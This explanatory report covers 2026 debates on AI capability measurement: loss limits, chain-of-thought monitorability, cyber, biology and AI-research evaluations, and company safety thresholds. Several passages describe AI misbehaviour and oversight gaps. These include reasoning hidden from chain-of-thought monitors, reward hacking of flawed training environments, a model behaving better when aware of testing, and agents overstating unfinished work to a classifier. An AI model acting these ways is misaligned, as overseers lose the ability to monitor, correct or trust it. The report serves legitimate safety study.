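Pachocki bases his case on the view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. If so, developers can use loss to anticipate an ability before anyone has written a test for it. Loss also summarises broad ability in one number and saturates less easily than a benchmark, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own. It applies equally whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027 and, as Lorica notes, he expects AI to contribute to them.

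The choice of a monitoring milestone has its own justification. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of another model, for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if a model needs to write down its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity would then be a rough measure of how far developers can still rely on chains of thought, even if it were a mediocre measure of everything else. The measure would be rough because, as draganover notes, changes to a model's architecture can further increase its ability to reason without writing.

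### A sevenfold acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Leaving out the unreleased model, they fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The lines fitted best with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

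If the faster rate continued from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about eleven weeks and 0.68 in about four months, by March 2027. That would leave developers very little time to agree on a first limit there.

The rate may not continue, because the drop in 2026 may include several years of delayed progress. While OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, it could have built up better data and methods and larger data centres without using all of them to train a new base model. Its loss would then have stayed flat for years and dropped steeply once it trained a model that used them. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year. If that is the underlying rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around September 2027 and 0.68 in early 2028.

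GPT-4.5 gives this explanation some support. It had reached 0.876 by February 2025, but OpenAI went back to weaker base models for most of the following year, so the chart understates what the company could do at the time. However, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-4.5's 0.876 is only about a fifth of the total fall to 0.761. Under this explanation, the rest would have to come from advances that OpenAI had not yet used in any model on the chart.

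Anthropic's loss declined more steadily than OpenAI's. It fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024, and reached 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237, and an unreleased model from November has 0.225. The decline was about 0.02 a year until April 2026 and has been about 0.04 a year since, though the acceleration would be much smaller without the unreleased models. Techkoll reports that METR also sees an acceleration at Anthropic, though a less clear one than at OpenAI, and thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss had been so flat before. The comparison suggests that delay explains some of OpenAI's sevenfold acceleration, but perhaps not all of it.

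Measurement problems could also have changed the shape of OpenAI's curve. Ord suspects an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also switched tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old one, and the flat part of the curve would hide a real improvement.

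Ord is also concerned that loss on code may exaggerate newer models' general progress, because they train on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The models' perplexities on code, web text and a mixture of other writing were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. OpenAI's own training data could still be an exception.

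### Why the capability indices did not speed up

If better base models make better finished models, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in measures of ability, but neither ECI nor METR's MCI shows a break in early 2026. In 2024, Epoch AI found that ECI sped up when reasoning models arrived, even though OpenAI's loss hardly moved.

On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR research note. They hypothesised that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model may turn 50,000 tokens of reasoning into a correct proof, while another with the same loss makes no progress. Benchmarks generally let models write as much as they need, so an improvement in this skill can raise an index even when loss stays the same. The balance between reducing loss and improving this skill has shifted over time at OpenAI, which could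 keep an index rising steadily while loss first stalls and then drops. Techkoll adds that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports, and that they don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with 2 points coming from better base models and 13 from better use of tokens. If the contribution of base models became seven times as large, it would be 14 points, and the index would keep its old pace only if the contribution from better use of tokens fell to 1 point. The hypothesis requires this kind of exact trade-off. That would be a coincidence, although a company could produce something like it by moving staff and computing power from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. The scales may also explain part of the mismatch, because neither 0.01 nats nor one index point represents a fixed amount of ability.

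Evaluators could test the hypothesis by measuring what models can do without written reasoning. Those scores leave out most of the benefit of extra tokens, so if the hypothesis is right, they should have started improving faster in early 2026, as loss did. OpenAI has published the relationship between its models' perplexity and their time horizons without a chain of thought, and draganover calls on all the leading developers to do the same.

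### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki. He agrees that developers must avoid a process in which AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He also agrees that loss is a much better guide to a model's ability than the total computation used to train it, but he objects to making loss the limit.

His most damaging evidence is that a limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, which scored 137 on the AECI, but allowed o3, which scored 149.

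Kaplan also argues that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Training programs normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and a developer could change how the adjustments shrink. It could also add training goals besides next-token prediction, switch to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of its training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and a developer might make some of them without intending to cheat. Customers pay for ability rather than low loss, so to lower its ECI score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors could more easily discover the lie.

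Commenters on Davidmanheim's post had already disagreed about how easily developers could game perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage. Outside evaluators could detect some attempts to game it by choosing the test text themselves, or by training the base model briefly on similar text and measuring again. If the loss fell unusually fast, the model had probably been better than it looked. These checks require access to the base model, so a limit that relied on companies' own reports would be weak.

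Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more dangerous training methods. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models, or slip ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and is graded. If the grading in one is flawed, heavy training can teach the model to exploit the flaw, and Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

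As evidence that stronger base models are safer, Kaplan compares four models that went through the later stages of training together. In an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores improved with the size of the base model, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was taking a test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim, because it varied the base model and not the amount of reinforcement learning.

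Kaplan concedes part of OpenAI's case on monitoring. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. He replies that better pretraining will also improve the models that monitor others. That would help them interpret written reasoning, but it is less clear how it would help with reasoning that a model never writes down. Pachocki and Kaplan worry about different dangers, and limiting one kind of training could reduce one danger while increasing the other.

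### How much would a cap slow progress?

Ivanov estimated how much models improve when perplexity stays the same. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokeniser. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the result held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

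Even this may be too optimistic about a cap. Companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements outside the base model than the companies in Ivanov's data, which were free to improve their base models. OpenAI gained 22 AECI points between GPT-4o and o3 in about a year, more than three times Ivanov's annual figure, with no meaningful change in loss. That gain came from switching to reasoning models. OpenAI can't repeat that switch, but another new training method could have a similar effect.

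This is why loss cannot be the only limit. A developer could measure loss accurately and comply honestly but still build much more dangerous models, so better tokeniser corrections or stricter audits would not solve the problem.

The cap would still help somewhat, since halving the pace would give safety researchers twice as long to prepare for a given level of ability. Larsen and colleagues considered a simple version in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought it was a good proposal, though not as good as others, and that perplexity limits could be part of an ideal set of rules.

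### What a loss limit would need alongside it

Adding a measure of the finished model would close the most obvious gap. A limit that applied at a loss of 0.89 or an AECI score of 140, whichever came first, would have covered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 but not GPT-4o. Loss would give an earlier warning, before reinforcement learning began, and the index would cover models that became stronger afterwards.

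Kaplan proposes such a combination. He would keep loss as an early warning and add an index such as ECI, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow. They could test unreleased models and check reported losses.

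Pachocki acknowledges two other weaknesses of loss, which call for similar additions. First, figures are hard to compare across companies. Testing models on a shared private text and reporting loss per character would largely solve this, and until then each company could follow the trend in its own models. Second, loss is detached from evaluations that people can act on. A loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model can break into a power company's network, so developers would still need a separate test for each danger.

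It is difficult to decide where the limits should go because the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. If it were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.65, the same step would remove 55%. Equal steps in loss could therefore bring increasingly large changes in ability, which is a reason to set later limits closer together and to revise them as results come in.

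None of these measures would stop research while a limit was in force. If developers waited at a loss of 0.70 for six months while their methods kept improving at the 2026 rate, they could train a model with a loss of about 0.62 on the day the limit ended, skipping the levels in between. Stein-Perlman raises this problem and adds that if another country stole the accumulated methods, the slowdown would probably end abruptly. He would rather limit computing power or delay the deployment of new models. An ECI limit would have the same flaw, because it also restricts finished models and not the research behind them. Kaplan's proposal partly addresses this by making companies wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

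## Which measures now track dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research?

Evaluators test separately for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, because pretraining loss and capability indices cannot identify specific dangers. In all three fields, they began with short tests that were quick to mark, which are now too easy for the best models. The replacements resemble the real dangers more closely, but they take longer and cost more.

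### Cybersecurity: from short exercises to simulated attacks

Evaluators once usually tested hacking skill with a set of short exercises, in each of which the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI's set has 95 exercises in four levels of difficulty, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also converts the results into time horizons, as METR does for software. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

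Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later had time horizons well above both trends.

Both models also reached the limit of what the test can measure. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Because there were so few failures, the upper ends of both estimates are very uncertain.

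AISI's harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps. The other is Cooling Tower. Models can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on the short tasks. AISI expects models, especially the newest, to get further with a higher limit.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models. If both had a 45% chance of success, a gap of three or more successes would occur about a quarter of the time. The Mythos Preview results came from a newer version than the one AISI had tested first, so a new version of a model can gain a dangerous ability under the same name.

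AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which can give earlier warning than a count of finished attacks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step and stops at its first failure. It will complete all 32 steps only about 3% of the time but will average almost nine. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks would need about 30 attempts, on average, to see one success.

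The ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. Completing a range is good evidence that a model could attack a small, poorly protected network once inside, but weak evidence that it could attack a bank with a security team watching for intruders. AISI is building new ranges and adding active defences.

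The two kinds of test also produce different estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model at hacking. On the short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. A government that relied on the short tasks would underestimate how far open-weight models lag at sustained attacks, and so how long defenders have to prepare.

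### Biology: from written questions to trials with novices

Evaluators used to judge the biological danger of AI models mainly with written questions, some multiple-choice and others about why an experiment had failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading models already outperform experts on such tests. A higher score therefore reveals little more about the danger.

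Written tests also reflect how a skilled user would question a model, because experts phrase the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

A controlled trial of uplift avoids these problems by measuring what people manage to do. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

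The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
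|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, they would have needed roughly 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The result shows that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out that they doubled a small chance of success, and a doubling could matter a great deal when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

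The AI group did better on most of the finer measures. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. People who are ahead at one step tend to be ahead at the next, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the best guess is a modest benefit, but AI may not have helped.

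Participants had trouble getting good help from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. During the study, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Better-trained users might have got more useful help from the models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain.

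### Why a slow trial goes out of date

The trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. By the month of publication, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Much of this delay is hard to avoid because researchers have to recruit people, wait while they learn, judge their samples and analyse the results. Almost eight months passed between the first session and publication. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found for mostly software tasks, they would grow more than fourfold in that time. Ability in biology may grow at a different rate, but a trial would remain current only if that ability grew very slowly.

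A reassuring result goes out of date faster than an alarming one. If the models of mid-2025 had helped novices a lot, stronger models would probably do so too. But their failure to help much is only weak evidence about later models, which may make fewer mistakes and give clearer explanations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Researchers could shorten future trials by measuring progress step by step, since participants who don't finish still provide some information. They could also repeat only the parts where earlier models failed. In cloning, for instance, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences, and evaluators can check for that error without a laboratory.

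### AI research: from benchmarks to records of real work

For AI research, developers once relied on benchmarks of programming and machine learning. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because the test had become saturated and contaminated, as its staff explained in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success on CORE-Bench rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. It argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also finds benchmarks insufficient, but warns that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

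OpenAI published such evidence in November 2026. It estimated how often its agents completed researchers' tasks without human help, grouping the tasks by the time a person would need. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

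If a typical task lies near the middle of its band, METR's formula for time horizons converts these rates to a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, and the October horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours METR measured for the best public models. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's comparison. These estimates are rough because each month has only two data points.

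Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. The average therefore depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing serving code, the average would be 36%. If monitoring grew to two fifths, the average would rise to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation may have affected its figures. Such changes could also lower the average, because researchers may delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents.

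### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

OpenAI could not check thousands of tasks by hand, so for an earlier report in September, *Research acceleration* (2026), it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents succeeded. The reported success rate excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that 40 of 100 tasks are clear successes, 47 are clear failures and 13 are uncertain. The reported rate would be 46% (40 of the 87 clear outcomes), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

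A classifier that was too generous would inflate the success rate but would not necessarily create a false trend. If it had counted 10% of all failures as successes in both months, the true rates for two-to-four-hour tasks would be 14% in March and 40% in October, a steeper rise than OpenAI reported. It would be a bigger problem if the classifier became easier to fool, for example because newer agents wrote more convincing accounts of work they had not finished. OpenAI could check for this by having people judge a random sample of tasks from each month.

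The September report also shows why it matters whether an agent worked unaided. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Both statements can be true, because an intern works under supervision. But a policymaker who heard only about the intern might greatly overestimate how independently the agents worked.

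Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. It estimated this share at 26% for August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and they may miss the same errors that Claude misses or give it too much credit. The company also has reasons to prefer a high figure, which advertises Claude, and a low one, which keeps the company further from its safety thresholds.

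The February figure limits how much work led by people the raters could have wrongly credited to Claude. If they had done so for 5% of that work, they would have reported about 5% in February even if Claude had led nothing. A constant error of that size therefore can't explain the rise, provided the method stayed the same. Shared work leaves more room for error because reasonable raters could disagree about who led when a person chooses the question and Claude designs and runs the experiment. Such cases probably became more common between February and August.

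Agents' share of the work can also differ from their share of the progress. If agents run many experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, their share of the work will rise even if the experiments add little. OpenAI's September report sorted agents' output by type and found that high-level planning made up a tiny fraction, but a few good decisions about what to study may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

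### Surveys, help requests and an outside test

Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids the need for an AI rater, but their answers are unreliable too. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. OpenAI instead asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much the agents speed up research.

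Records of what people do can sometimes be more informative than their opinions. OpenAI counted the questions that researchers posted in a main internal channel for technical help and found that the number had fallen. Raters could not bias this count, and OpenAI did not know of another human-run channel that had taken over the questions. One team had also stopped holding help sessions. The decline is good evidence that agents now solve many routine technical problems, but it does not show whether agents have good research ideas.

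Outside organisations can run their own tests on real work, as Epoch AI does with its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, with an average score of 65%. A report with one serious error may earn most of the marks and still need to be redone, so the score doesn't show how much of the work was ready to use. Epoch AI's work differs from training a frontier model, so its test can check the companies' general conclusions but not their exact figures.

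### The price of realism

| Field | Earlier test | Newer measure | What the newer measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Short hacking exercises | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Active defences and gaining initial access |
| Biology | Written questions | Laboratory trials with novices | The newest models, skilled users and obtaining materials |
| AI research | Programming and machine learning benchmarks | Company records of real work | A fixed set of tasks and an independent rater |

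Tests of single agents also do not measure what large groups of agents can do together.

The newer measures require far more resources. Ten attempts at a cyber range, at 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens, about four times as many as one attempt at each of AISI's 95 short tasks under its usual token limit. The biology trial needed much more human effort. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total, not counting staff time.

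Cyber ranges are the easiest of the three to repeat, because AISI can give the next model the same network. A biology trial needs new participants every time, since the first group has learned from the experience. Different novices, a different laboratory or better training in using AI could change the result. OpenAI's tasks change from month to month with its research. The company could make its measurements more repeatable by saving some tasks with their original code and data and giving them to each new model, though those tasks would eventually become too easy as well.

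How much outsiders depend on the companies also varies by field. In cybersecurity, AISI designs and runs its own ranges and needs developers mainly for early access to models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. In AI research, companies hold nearly all the evidence and decide what to publish. Even METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative.

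Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who will monitor measures such as Claude's share of the research, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They could rate a random sample of projects and compare their ratings with those given by Anthropic's models. The public cannot compare Anthropic with OpenAI using current figures, but could if evaluators used the same definition of "led" at both companies.

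The older, shorter tests can still rule out dangerous capabilities in weaker models, so evaluators can save the slower, more expensive cyber ranges and trials for models that pass. The strongest models pass almost every short test, so evaluators have to start the ranges and trials early enough to have results before release.

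## How do company safety frameworks decide a threshold when the tests have saturated?

Developers define most capability thresholds by what a model could do in the world, such as replace a company's researchers or a weapons expert with rare skills. They used to show that a model was below a threshold by pointing to tests it failed. The strongest models now pass many of those tests, so companies rely more on staff surveys, expert trials, trends and comparisons with earlier models, which leave more room for judgement.

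### How three companies word their thresholds

METR compared the frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds among the elements they share. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a catastrophic weapon of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Another threshold covers AI systems that companies rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later catastrophe much more likely.

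Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, compared with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

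OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High models could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical models could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, under the wording discussed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

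Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

These descriptions don't say how to measure the ability. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document gives no details of its tests. Google DeepMind (2025) starts with early-warning tests, then assesses a model's capabilities as a whole before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

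Each company makes the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and decide what to do with the models. They then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI makes recommendations and management decides. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google DeepMind can deploy a model broadly.

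### What a rule-out test can establish

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. They pick a task that any such researcher could do, such as reproducing a published result, and try hard to get the model to perform at its best. If it still fails, it probably can't do the job, because the job includes that task and many harder ones. If it passes, they know only that it can do one part of the job.

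How much a company learns from a model passing a test depends on how often a harmless model would pass. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time.

| Assumption | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models pass 20% of the time | 0.7% | 35% |
| Harmless models pass 90% of the time | 5% | 10.5% |
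| As in the first row, but poor testing makes dangerous models fail 30% of the time | 4% | 28% |

In the second row, almost every capable model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, so a pass barely changes the estimate of danger. The third row shows why a failure is reassuring only after serious testing.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that if a model aces every test for some property, the developer should either presume that the model has it or admit that it needed better tests. Rule-out tests are deliberately easier than the real danger, so passing them was never meant to prove that a model is dangerous. But the point about needing better tests still holds, because a company whose tests have all saturated has lost its evidence of safety. It needs either new evidence or a rule for acting without any.

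An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the company needed positive evidence that the model was well short of them. OpenAI applied similar reasoning in August 2026 to Astra, then an upcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that, based on its tests and expert assessments, OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI did not have to show that Astra had this ability before giving this warning.

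### Claude Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 staff

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its policy at the time set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card, the testing and safety document that a developer publishes with a model. The card says that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so they no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the next level of autonomy. On one task, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an experimental harness helped the model achieve a 427-fold speed-up, above both the threshold of 100 and a further mark of 300.

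Anthropic (2026) still concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that ruling the threshold out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, so that the decision would not rest on those assessments alone. Anthropic would have had to make a similar case about misalignment if the model had crossed the threshold.

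The staff survey was the main evidence that replaced the tests, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why METR considered it weak. Only 16 people answered it. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 people who all put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as 16 who put it at 1%.

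Five of the sixteen employees surveyed initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or judged the model less capable on reflection. One never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that the company had pressed these employees hard, but it objected to following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If one person had overstated the risk by misreading the question and another had understated it, this method would have corrected only the first mistake. The company also stated in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out.

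METR also objected to the threshold itself. AI systems that did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, and a company that checked only for full automation would miss this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence, but they had not yet happened in February, when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

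### Ruling out by comparison and by trend

Anthropic rewrote its policy two weeks after publishing the sabotage report. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model assessed under the new version. *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, says the new policy puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. Anthropic still had to reach its judgement that risks remained low without much help from many of the concrete tests, because Mythos Preview had saturated them.

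Later system cards often compare a new model with one that Anthropic has already assessed. Anthropic ruled out Claude Sonnet 5 having reached the automated research threshold because it scored lower than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing the company's researchers. These comparisons are sensible and take little effort, but any mistake in assessing Mythos 5 carries over to the assessments of the other two models.

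The evidence on Mythos 5 was indirect. In June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model's ability was roughly on trend and that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

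When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

A trend is useful evidence as long as models improve steadily. It is least reliable when a new model is much better than its predecessors at something dangerous, which is the case thresholds exist to catch. An evaluator who assumes the new model is on trend, because the tests can't show otherwise, would miss such a jump.

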